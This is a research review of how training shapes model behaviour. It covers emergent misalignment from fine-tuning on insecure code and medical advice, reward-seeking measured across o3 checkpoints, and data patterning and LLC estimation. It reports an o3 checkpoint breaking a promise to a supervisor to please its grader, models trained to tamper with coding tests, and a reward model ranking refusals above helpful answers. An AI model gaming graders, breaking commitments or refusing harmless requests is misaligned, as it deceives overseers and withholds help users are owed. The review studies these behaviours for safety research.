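Schreiber and Goldstein asked whether a model could learn to write insecure code without becoming misaligned more broadly. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on secure code. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned if its average score was significantly lower than the control's.

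Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest models, became misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed. For these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint without a significant gap and measured how much of the task the model had learned by then:

(S_start − S_now) / (S_start − S_end),

where S is a score for the security of the model's code, which falls as it learns the task. The table gives the last "safe" step out of 40, with the share of the task learned by then in brackets.

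| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Step 24 (96.6%) | Step 12 (75.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Step 8 (93.3%) | Step 8 (100%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No significant gap | Step 28 (87.2%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | No significant gap | Step 32 (100%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | No significant gap | Step 36 (98.5%) |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task. Misalignment could still appear early in the run, as in DeepSeek-V3.1, where it began after a fifth of the steps. The exact timing is uncertain because Schreiber and Goldstein say they saved a checkpoint every five steps, but the steps they list are multiples of four.

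According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch saw a similar order, with alignment deteriorating last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. Alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour.

The test is too weak to justify the word "safe", because a gap can be large without being statistically significant. With the first seed, the finished DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored 1.34 points below its control and counted as unaffected, while a gap of 1.02 points counted as misalignment in Qwen3-235B. Schreiber and Goldstein also searched backwards from the end and accepted the first checkpoint that passed, so a lucky result at one checkpoint could make the safe period look longer than it was.

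A developer also can't reuse the stopping point from an earlier run. Qwen3-235B was safe until step 24 with one seed but only until step 12 with the other. A model that passes ordinary tests may already have changed. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, although the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its control.

Stopping early worked much less well when Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task, and no run could be stopped early enough to avoid misalignment while keeping 90% of the task. Giving bad medical advice disregards people's safety, which is also what the test sentences measure, so a model can hardly learn the task without becoming misaligned. The insecure code task has much less in common with the test.

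Even for code, a model can become less truthful before it has learned much of the task. In 13 runs, the model became less truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Early stopping could have prevented this in 11 of them, but in the other two, truthfulness fell before the model had learned 6% of the task.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance and showed 76.5% less misalignment. They tried only one reduced rate, and without checkpoints they couldn't tell whether the lower rate had prevented the misalignment or only delayed it.

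### Preference training

Researchers have published few checkpoint studies of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked. A popular method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the loss

−log σ(β[Δ⁺ − Δ⁻]),

where Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the changes in the log-probability of the preferred and rejected answers since the start of training, β is a positive constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

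The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in log-probability of the preferred and rejected answers. If the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 1 and that of the rejected answer falls by 3, the loss improves, even though the preferred answer is now less than half as likely as before. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland described this in 2024 as a "squeezing effect". As Rao and colleagues summarise it, long DPO training can make even the desired answers less likely. A plot of the loss would show steady improvement throughout, so researchers need to track both probabilities across checkpoints.

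### Siding with the grader

In RL, a model can earn a high reward by doing what its developers intended or by working out what the grader wants. If the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two strategies look the same from outside. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. For each checkpoint, they did the following:

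1. Write thousands of artificial documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority prefers the opposite. Write a second set with the preferences swapped.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the checkpoint on each set. The documents describe only what the authorities want, never how a model behaves.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and measure how often each shows the behaviour.

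If p is the rate in the copy that believes the grader prefers the behaviour and q is the rate in the other copy, the gap is

log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The second authority is needed because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing, and then comply to help them.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it needs the tool to finish the task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%. The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint's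 rate was already close to 87% before it had read any documents, so the new belief mainly made it more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

They also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three style choices, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 tests, the gap grew during training for every pair that included the grader and changed little for the other pairs. This makes a general improvement in absorbing documents a less likely explanation, since that should have raised all the gaps. The increase was clear in two of the four main coding tests, and results were mixed in the other two.

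The evidence comes from a single RL run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, was a first attempt to reproduce the effect in another model. It compared checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after RL and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

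They measured behaviour, but they also cite evidence about a model's internals from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5. Using probes, Anthropic's researchers found that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat in, and that this difference grew over training. When they pushed the model's internal vectors away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This evidence is closer to a developmental result than the behavioural tests are, because it links a growing representation to the model's behaviour.

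Reward-seeking may also connect RL to emergent misalignment. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that misalignment can arise when a model learns to reward-hack, or earn reward by cheating. Højmark and colleagues describe the finding as showing that rewarding behaviour developers didn't intend can lead to misbehaviour in unrelated situations. Using their own method, they found a related result in models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to tamper with coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. These comparisons use finished models, so they can't show whether cheating or reward-seeking came first.

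### Why some traits spread

A model that starts RL already has many habits, each present in some share of its answers. Population genetics suggests a way to predict which of them will spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies it to GRPO. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the answers and has an average advantage Ā, each batch adds

κηπĀ

to its log-weight, where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Now suppose that the behaviour earns g standard deviations more reward than the alternatives. Its advantage is then (1 − π)g, because the group average already includes the behaviour's own share. If we treat the alternatives as one competing behaviour, they lose as much log-weight as the first one gains, so the log-odds of the behaviour rise by

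2κηπ(1 − π)g

per batch. A behaviour found in 1% of answers therefore gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than an equally rewarded one found in half of them. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of advantage "rich-get-richer" and uses it to argue that the checkpoint at which RL begins has a large influence on the result.

Beam's developers compared predictions with results in 318 post-training runs. A behaviour's frequency after supervised fine-tuning helped predict its frequency after RL, but some behaviours changed dramatically. Predictions improved when the developers also accounted for how much the reward favoured each behaviour.

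Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a more general account in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several RL pipelines. They aim to find the pressures that make misaligned traits spread, so that developers can address the cause.

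*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A trick that works in only one of 100 environments is reinforced only there, whereas working out what the grader wants can earn reward in all of them. In the paper's toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking win out even if it is very rare at the start, and the variety needed follows roughly a power law in its initial frequency. The hypothesis is consistent with the rise in the o3 run, but Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the diversity of the training, so their data can't test it.

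Equations like these describe average pressure and leave out chance. With 64 answers per batch, a trait found in 1% of answers is missing from more than half of all batches, and training can't reinforce it in those batches. Runs can also diverge widely, as Zhong (2026) found in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*. Zhong trained the same small model 60 times, for 600 steps each, on the same prompts in the same order, and let it choose its own rewards. One run produced a model that claimed human-like feelings, another produced a model that praised its own answers as perfect, and others ended differently. Because the model also set the rewards, small early differences could grow, so runs would probably diverge less with an ordinary grader. Zhong calls it a toy project, but it had 60 runs and checkpoints every 50 steps, while the o3 study had one run and four checkpoints.

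## Can the structures that form be chosen through the training data?

To some extent, researchers can use the training data to choose which structures form. By changing only the training data of small transformers, they have sped up or blocked the formation of the induction circuit and changed which of two rules a network learns. They have also used their method of choosing data to make a reward model with 9 billion weights less biased towards long answers. The method predicts the direction of a change better than its size, and few of the experiments compare it with simpler ways of choosing data.

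### Running susceptibilities in reverse

A susceptibility predicts how a component would respond to a small change in the data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet start from the response they want and solve for the data change that should produce it, a method they call patterning.

Let dμ list the wanted changes in some structural quantities, such as one number for each attention head. Let dh list the changes in how much each token counts in training. Leaving out the constant factor nβ, linear response gives

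dμ = χ dh,

where χ is the response matrix, this time with one row per head and one column per token. There are far more tokens than heads, so many data changes would have the same effect. The smallest of them, measured by the sum of squares, is

dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix.

To compute χ⁺, one splits χ into modes by singular value decomposition. Each mode has a data pattern v, a structural pattern u and a strength σ. Changing the data by v changes the structure by σu. The pseudoinverse measures how much of the target lies along each u, divides by σ, and changes the data by that amount of v:

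dh = Σ (u·dμ / σ) v,

where the sum runs over the modes with σ above zero.

Suppose one kind of text affects only the first of two heads, with strength 2, and another kind affects only the second, with strength 0.1. Moving the first head by 0.2 takes a data change of 0.2/2 = 0.1, while moving the second by the same amount takes 0.2/0.1 = 2. If these numbers are shares of the training mix, the first change is a modest 10% and the second is an impossible 200%. If the second strength were zero, no change in the data could move the second head. For a target of moving both heads by 0.2, the pseudoinverse would then give a data change that moves the first and leaves the second alone, which is the closest achievable result.

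Real models also have strong and weak modes. In the two-layer language model from earlier sections, the first principal component of the susceptibilities accounts for 95.75% of the variance, the second for 2.24% and the fifth for 0.24%. Because variance is proportional to σ², the data change required for a given shift is about 6.5 times as large along the second component as along the first, and about 20 times as large along the fifth.

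Weak modes also magnify errors. If the true strength in the example were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the second head would move only half as far as planned. Wang and colleagues repeat a warning from Elliott and Murfet that a good estimate of χ doesn't guarantee a good estimate of χ⁺. The suggested remedy is to replace 1/σ with σ/(σ² + r) for a small constant r. With r = 0.01, the factor for the strong mode stays at about 0.5, while the factor for the weak one falls from 10 to 5. The published experiments don't use this correction.

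### Speeding up or blocking the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues had found that the second principal component pairs repeated sequences in the text with the heads of the induction circuit. According to the equation, giving extra weight to the tokens at the negative end of that component should therefore strengthen the circuit. These are mostly tokens that continue a repeated sequence. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, left the weights of tokens at the other end unchanged, and trained four models at each setting.

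Induction heads almost never formed with a multiplier of 0. With a multiplier of 2 or 4, they formed earlier and scored higher on the prefix-matching test. The unmodified models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while the models with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

Every reweighted model ended with a higher loss on ordinary text than the unmodified one. Removing the induction tokens had the further side effect of changing the susceptibilities for numbers, word parts and opening brackets. Estimating enough susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

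That effort is hard to justify for this circuit, because a short program can find repeated sequences without using susceptibilities. The experiment confirms that the equation gives the right direction, but Wang and Murfet didn't compare it with such a program.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, reached a similar result with a different method. They used classical influence functions, restricted to the weights of one head, to find the training sequences that contributed most to its function. Then they retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. Duplicating up to 10% of the sequences made induction heads form sooner, and deleting them delayed or weakened the heads. As a control, which the patterning experiment lacks, they also duplicated or deleted random sequences, and this had almost no effect. Many of the influential sequences were repetitive LaTeX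 or XML.

In these runs, the heads eventually reached similar scores regardless of the intervention. Even when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the training sequences, the induction scores rose noticeably. The circuit evidently draws on a pattern found throughout the data, so deleting the most influential examples only slows its formation. Blocking the circuit required a multiplier of 0 on nearly every token that shows the pattern.

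### Choosing between two rules

In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to influence which algorithm a network learns. The task, taken from Li and colleagues, is to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. The training data leave out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network can therefore classify all the training data correctly either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. Wang and Murfet then test the network on the omitted sequences. A network that checks the nesting rejects them and scores near 1, while one that only counts accepts them and scores near 0.

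Both rules have the same training loss, so in the free energy formula the posterior prefers the one with the lower LLC. To favour nesting, one should raise the LLC of the counting solution and lower that of the nesting solution. If the two rows of χ are uncorrelated and equally long, the pseudoinverse reduces to a simple rule, which is to change each example's weight in proportion to

χ(counting) − χ(nesting).

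Wang and Murfet estimated these values for 1,024 sequences, using three networks that had learned each rule. Two types of sequence stood out at the extremes. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" sequences are off by two in their count and have closing brackets too early for much of their length. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of each type, used them to replace either over a third or about two-thirds of the incorrect training sequences, and trained 100 networks on each dataset.

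With the original data, the average test score was 0.310. With extra "almost nested" sequences, it fell to 0.004, and all 100 networks learned to count. With extra "almost equal" sequences, it rose to 0.497. Both rules reject every sequence Wang and Murfet added, so none of these sequences individually favored one rule over the other.

The theory correctly predicted only one of the two mechanisms. Adding "almost nested" sequences raised the LLC of the nesting solutions and barely changed that of the counting ones, as predicted. Adding "almost equal" sequences should have raised the LLC of the counting solutions, but it lowered the LLC of all the solutions. It lowered that of the nesting solutions most, so the balance between the two still shifted in the predicted direction. Wang and Murfet suspect that the change was too large for a linear approximation.

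There may also be a simpler explanation. An "almost nested" sequence is wrong only in its count, so it gives the network practice in counting. An "almost equal" sequence is easier to reject by its order. A researcher might have guessed this without measuring anything, so an experiment with hand-picked examples would show how much the susceptibilities added.

### Editing the data by hand

Wang and Murfet changed the training data by hand in two ways to test whether data shape the maps of susceptibilities at all. In one, they replaced each run of spaces with a single space. The spacing fin no longer formed properly, and its tokens spread out across the map. The loss was slightly higher on the original text but nearly the same on text without long runs of spaces, so the model mainly got worse at predicting the pattern they had removed.

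The other edit turned half of all closing curly brackets into runs of 1 to 50 brackets. A new fin appeared, with tokens ordered by how many brackets came before them, and the loss on the original text hardly changed. Creating a structure is more convincing evidence of control through the training data than destroying one. But neither edit used the patterning equation, and the results suggest that simple filtering or duplication is enough when a pattern is easy to describe.

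The argument for patterning is stronger when nobody can specify the pattern to filter out. Such a pattern may be spread over many examples that look harmless individually, and a filter would miss most of them.

### Reducing style bias in a reward model

Reward models tend to prefer long answers with headings and lists, partly because people's preferences in the training data lean the same way. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce this bias in a model based on Gemma 2 9B, which they trained on 74,508 pairs of answers, each with one preferred and one rejected answer.

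To define the bias, they used RM-Bench, a test that includes a short, a detailed and a formatted version of each answer. The better answer has a richer style than the worse one on Easy questions, the same style on Normal questions, and a plainer style on Hard questions. A model that relies on style therefore does well on Easy questions and badly on Hard ones.

The three observables were the losses on Easy, Normal and Hard questions, and the target was (2, −1, −2). This asks for a higher loss on Easy questions and a lower one on the others. Training pair j then gets the weight

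ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ⁺dμ)ⱼ,

where α sets the strength of the intervention. For the 5.3% of pairs with a negative weight, Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They also tried a finer target with 15 observables, one for each level of difficulty in each of five subject areas. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds.

| Test | Original data | 3 observables | 15 observables |
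|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| Easy, harmless requests that look alarming | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The gain of 14.2 points on Hard questions is large but uneven, with 36 points for chat and almost nothing for code. The fourth row shows a serious side effect. With three observables, the model often ranked a refusal above a helpful answer when a harmless request sounded dangerous.

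Wang and colleagues traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. The method had treated these pairs as examples of length bias and reduced their average weight to 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 raised accuracy on the alarming-looking requests back to 83.0% without reducing the gain on Hard questions. The finer target avoided most of the problem because it included that subject area, but it lowered performance more on RewardBench 2, a separate test. An observable can only guard against damage to the behavior it measures, and the researchers found this damage because their benchmark happened to include those requests.

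The evaluation is also not fully independent, because Wang and colleagues took both the target and the main test from RM-Bench and consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose the settings.

The researchers compared patterning with a rule that sets weights by length alone. The length rule raised accuracy on Hard questions to 72.0% but cut accuracy on Easy ones to 46.3% and lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. This suggests that weighting by length alone doesn't explain patterning's result. However, they tuned the strength of patterning but set the length rule's strength by a formula and ran it once, so a tuned length rule might do much better.

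SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features while the model runs, needs no retraining and raised other reward models' scores on Hard questions by up to 13.2 points. For patterning, just estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors. Collecting better data can achieve far more than either method. A reward model with 8 billion weights, from a series trained on 26 million curated pairs, scored 86.5% on Hard questions.

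Some of the work can be reused for other models. The weights from the 9B model improved accuracy on Hard questions by 16.0 points in a 2B version of Gemma 2 and by 13.6 points in a 27B version. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

The intervention was far too strong for the theory behind it. Taken literally, the equation predicted changes in the losses about as large as the losses themselves. Wang and colleagues therefore used the equation only to find a direction and chose the strength by trial and error. The direction still worked in experiments, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

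### Does it matter when the data appear?

All these interventions kept the same weighting throughout training, but the right weighting may change as training proceeds. Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with 3 million parameters, multiplying the loss on induction tokens by 4 during one 500-step window per run and varying when the window started. Without the intervention, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight within the first 1,500 steps delayed the heads or stopped stable ones from forming. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500 it made little difference, and from step 4,000 it made the heads form sooner, as early as step 5,000. Each window was tested in only one run, so the exact boundaries are uncertain.

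The experiments on critical periods and on BERT's syntactic attention also found that timing matters. In language-model pre-training, it is difficult to change when a type of data appears without also changing how much of it appears. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained models with 100 million to 1 billion weights on either English or one of four alternatives (code, mathematics, German or Finnish) for the first half of training, then on mostly English text for the second half. The models that started with an alternative ended with a higher loss on English. But they had also been trained on much less English, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of order.

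Their remedy, which replaces 30% of all batches with a sample of the later English data, has the same problem. It lowered the final English loss in every combination they tested at 1 billion weights, but it also trained the models more on English. Their experiments with small image classifiers are more informative because the second phase continued until accuracy levelled off. In those experiments, early training on random labels did lasting harm to narrow networks but almost none to wide ones.

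*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the amounts of abstract and language data equal. Training on the abstract data before language improved later question answering. Inserting it during language training helped less, and adding it afterwards did not improve question answering on average, even at the best learning rate tested.

The best time to introduce safety interventions can depend on how people will use the model. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares starting at 0%, 20% and 60% of pre-training. The later starts produced the safest base models with ordinary sampling of the model's answers, but starting at the beginning was best with a modified decoding method.

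The order of the training data may also affect the pace of a model's development more than the phases it goes through. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia models on randomly ordered text and on three orderings by linguistic difficulty. In an analysis using hidden Markov models, the models went through the same sequence of phases under every ordering but spent different amounts of time in each.

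An existing training run might suggest a good order for the training data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far each example's update moved a Pythia model towards its final weights. Literature contributed relatively more early in training, and science and technology relatively more later. The study didn't retrain any models, so it is unknown whether showing the data in that order would help. The estimates are also least accurate early in training. In a check on Pythia-70M, their correlation with exact values was 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and 0.95 after step 100,000.

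The timing results suggest a weakness in how Wang and Murfet applied patterning. They computed their token weights from a finished model and used them from the first step of a new run, when the same tokens may have a different or even opposite effect. They plan to change the data during training instead, and expect that small changes at the right moments could need less computation than one large calculation in advance.

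## Do the methods work on large models?

The methods work only partly on large models. Estimating the LLC is computationally feasible for a language model with 7 billion weights, and the estimates rise as the model gets harder to compress. But in the first comparison with a known circuit in a pretrained language model, the standard sampler moved the weights so far that the model's predictions changed, so it is unclear what the estimates mean at this size. Outside researchers also can't follow the most capable models through training, because the companies that train them don't release the intermediate checkpoints.

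### What does an estimate cost?

Like training, SGLD computes gradients of the loss, but it needs somewhat more memory. Timaeus's rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample from its local posterior. Timaeus found that a few hundred samples, spread over a handful of chains, often gave consistent results even for larger models.

For Pythia-6.9B, Urdshals and colleagues ran four chains of 100 steps, and each step used 32 texts of 2,048 tokens. That makes

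4 × 100 × 32 × 2,048 ≈ 26 million tokens.

One LLC estimate takes roughly as much computation as 12 or 13 steps of Pythia's training, each of which uses about 2.1 million tokens. The estimate took 3.5 hours on one H200 graphics processor, so covering all 154 public checkpoints would take about 540 hours, or little more than 1% of the computation in the training run.

Measuring single components takes much more compute. Pythia-1B has 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, so measuring each one at all 154 checkpoints takes 144 × 154 = 22,176 estimates. At 26 million tokens each, these estimates use about 580 billion tokens, nearly twice as many as the training run. Researchers can reduce this total by using shorter texts, smaller batches or fewer checkpoints.

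To calculate susceptibilities, researchers also have to compute the loss on every token they want to study, at every draw. With 400 draws and the 780,000 tokens that Gordon and colleagues used, that is 312 million token losses for each head. Baker and colleagues needed 16 A100 processors for 50 hours each to calculate per-token susceptibilities for the two-layer language model, which has only 3 million weights. That is a lot of computing for an academic group but a small amount for a company that trains frontier models.

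### Compression as a check

Urdshals and colleagues' check on their estimates, compressing each checkpoint, rests on a short argument. Suppose a model has d weights and stores each with b bits. The possible settings then form a grid, and each grid cell takes up a fraction of about 2^(−bd) of the available volume. For rounding to be safe, a cell should fit inside the region where the loss rises by less than ε, whose volume is roughly ε^λ. Setting the two equal gives

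b ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε),

so a model with a higher LLC should need more bits per weight.

Urdshals and colleagues rounded every weight to one of n evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest n that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Within each model, n increased with the estimated LLC, and straight lines fitted the checkpoints they used with an R² of at least 0.98. However, they left some checkpoints out of the fits, and used none after step 90,000 because Pythia's training seemed unstable there.

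A more serious problem is that both the LLC and n grow during training. Plotting n against the training step gave similar curves, so the LLC may predict compressibility no better than the training step does. A stricter test would compare models trained for equally long but with different LLCs. The relationship was also weaker for other kinds of compression. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the relationship levelled off late in the training of Pythia-6.9B.

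The formula can't explain the fit either, because the estimated LLCs are only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. In a model with 6.9 billion weights, a rise in the LLC from 100 to 500 should change b by less than a ten-millionth of a bit, too little to detect. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values among the main problems with LLC estimation.

### A circuit to compare with

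In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested more directly what the estimates mean. They first found a circuit in Pythia-1B without using the LLC, then checked whether the loss landscape changed along with the circuit.

The task has a known algorithm. The model reads a string of nested brackets of four types and has to predict the next closing bracket, which must match the most recent bracket still open. The finished model ranks the correct closing bracket first at 59.5% of the positions. In most of its errors, it ranks an opening bracket first, which would usually be legal too.

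Ji and colleagues ablated every component, then restored components until the model regained 80% of its preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one. With further tests, they assigned roles to 26 components: some identify the tokens, others track the open brackets, and later ones determine which type of closing bracket is needed and output it. Removing the signal that records the open brackets lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random signals of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. These results support the circuit well, at least for artificial strings.

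### How far does the sampler move the weights?

The LLC describes the landscape close to a checkpoint, so the sampler should stay where the model still makes nearly the same predictions. Ji and colleagues tested whether plain SGLD does this on five components and on the whole model, at four checkpoints. With standard settings, a typical chain ended about three times the weights' typical size away from its starting point. None of the 48 chains ended in the region where predictions were preserved. In at least 21 of the 24 cases, the estimated LLC was negative, which is impossible for a true LLC.

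Most of this movement comes from the noise, which moves each weight by about √(δs) over s steps of size δ, or 0.04 for 160 steps of size 10⁻⁵. The spring meant to hold the weights in place lets them spread by about 1/√γ, or 0.1 for the standard γ of 100, so it hardly restrains them.

Holding each weight to within about 5% of its typical size would require a γ of roughly 700,000. At that strength, the samples reflect only the spring (in Bayesian terms, the prior), so no value of γ solves both problems.

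Urdshals and colleagues used an adaptive sampler with other settings, so their chains may have moved less. They also cite a proof by Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet that the temperature controls the resolution, which suggests that samples taken far from the checkpoint might give a coarse picture of the landscape rather than a wrong one. But this is hard to argue if the sampled models no longer work. In an earlier sweep with a much weaker pull towards low loss, Ji and colleagues saw the whole model's loss on closing brackets rise from 1.4 to 10.6, close to the 10.8 that guessing uniformly among all the tokens in the vocabulary would give.

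### Measuring the curvature directly

Ji and colleagues instead used small random disturbances and checked that they preserved the predictions. They measured the loss as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. This makes every checkpoint an exact minimum and avoids the problem of sampling on a slope. The curvature of this loss is the Fisher information. If the loss is quadratic, the contributions of the separate directions add up to an LLC estimate of

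½ Σ tμ / (1 + tμ),

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues μ of the component's Fisher matrix and t = nβ/γ. For small t, the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace, so it depends on how steep the landscape is. For large t, it becomes half the number of directions that the predictions constrain, which is closer to the LLC of the theory.

Between t = 10,000 and t = 1,000,000, the count roughly quadrupled with each tenfold increase in t instead of leveling off as it should, so no single value stands out as the component's LLC. At t = 10,000, everything beyond the quadratic part of the loss made up only about 0.03% of the estimate, even though the LLC's theoretical advantage over curvature is that it can distinguish different kinds of flat direction.

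### Did the landscape change with the circuit?

For each of the 144 components, Ji and colleagues compared the Fisher trace with the effect of ablating that component. They ranked the changes in each measure between neighbouring checkpoints and calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. They adjusted the correlation for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step, and the median over all components was 0.51.

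This seems to mean that a component's Fisher trace reveals when that component becomes important. But when Ji and colleagues paired each trace with the median ablation curve of all the components, the correlation was still 0.50. Most of the agreement therefore comes from a trend that the whole model shares. Two other measures were more specific (their correlations also adjust for the Fisher trace):

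| Measure of the component | With its own ablation curve | With the median ablation curve |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions (t = 1,000,000) | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling its output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The last measure is almost a small ablation, so its high score is no surprise. The count is a fairer test of SLT. Its correlation with ablation was 0.09 for the 26 components inside the circuit, which matter most for the task, and 0.47 for the 118 outside it.

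Ji and colleagues attribute this to a circuit component that keeps getting stronger along directions the predictions already constrain. For example, in the loss ½s²(θ − 1)², θ is a weight with a trained value of 1. Setting θ to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which grows with s, but the LLC is 1/2 for any s above zero. The LLC therefore can't, by definition, measure this kind of growth.

Overlapping components caused another failure. Pythia-1B has eight first-layer heads that can partly substitute for each other. The sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the summed effects of ablating each head separately (0.71), but not with the effect of ablating all eight together (0.03).

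Unlike the local measures, the standard sampler's estimates tracked how well a probe could read the distance to the last open bracket from the model's internal vectors, with a correlation of 0.46. But the correlation fell to 0.02 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so we can't use the estimates to tell when that information appeared.

### From artificial brackets to natural text

At the final checkpoint, components with higher LLC estimates tended to have larger ablation effects on the artificial strings, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Ji and colleagues used a small t here, and the estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, so the result is more about curvature than degeneracy.

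On natural text that contains brackets, the correlation was only 0.16, and for attention heads alone it was slightly negative. Part of the drop may be noise, since the natural texts had 177 closing brackets to score, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings.

Both correlations also depend on how the disturbances are scaled. Ji and colleagues had scaled each disturbance to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When they disturbed all the weights by the same absolute amount, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. These estimates are sensitive to such choices, although a true LLC wouldn't be.

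Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model on one artificial task, mainly with one batch of inputs and one choice of units. They repeated the measurements for 33 components on new strings and got similar results. They have not identified the circuit on natural text.

### Who has the checkpoints?

According to Ji and colleagues' review of earlier work, researchers have applied these methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to Wang and colleagues' reward model with 9 billion. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the open models in the fine-tuning experiments on insecure code, has 671 billion weights. In early 2025, Timaeus planned to scale the methods to models with tens of billions of weights that year, and possibly hundreds of billions.

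Open weights give researchers only part of what they need. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as having published the weights of frontier models, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had published only those of less capable models. With only a finished model, researchers can estimate its final LLC but can't track how the LLC changed over training. They also need a sample of the training data to define the loss, and developers often keep that data private too.

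A large developer can easily afford to store checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, 154 checkpoints of a model with 671 billion weights take up about 207 terabytes. But companies have commercial and security reasons to keep them private.

*Model access for third parties*, a LessWrong post, argues that outsiders who study AI systems need services for fine-tuning models and inspecting their internals. SGLD requires more access than that, because it adds noise to the weights at every step. A company could run the sampler itself and share only the results, but outsiders would then have to trust its choice of settings, and the Pythia-1B results depended heavily on such settings.

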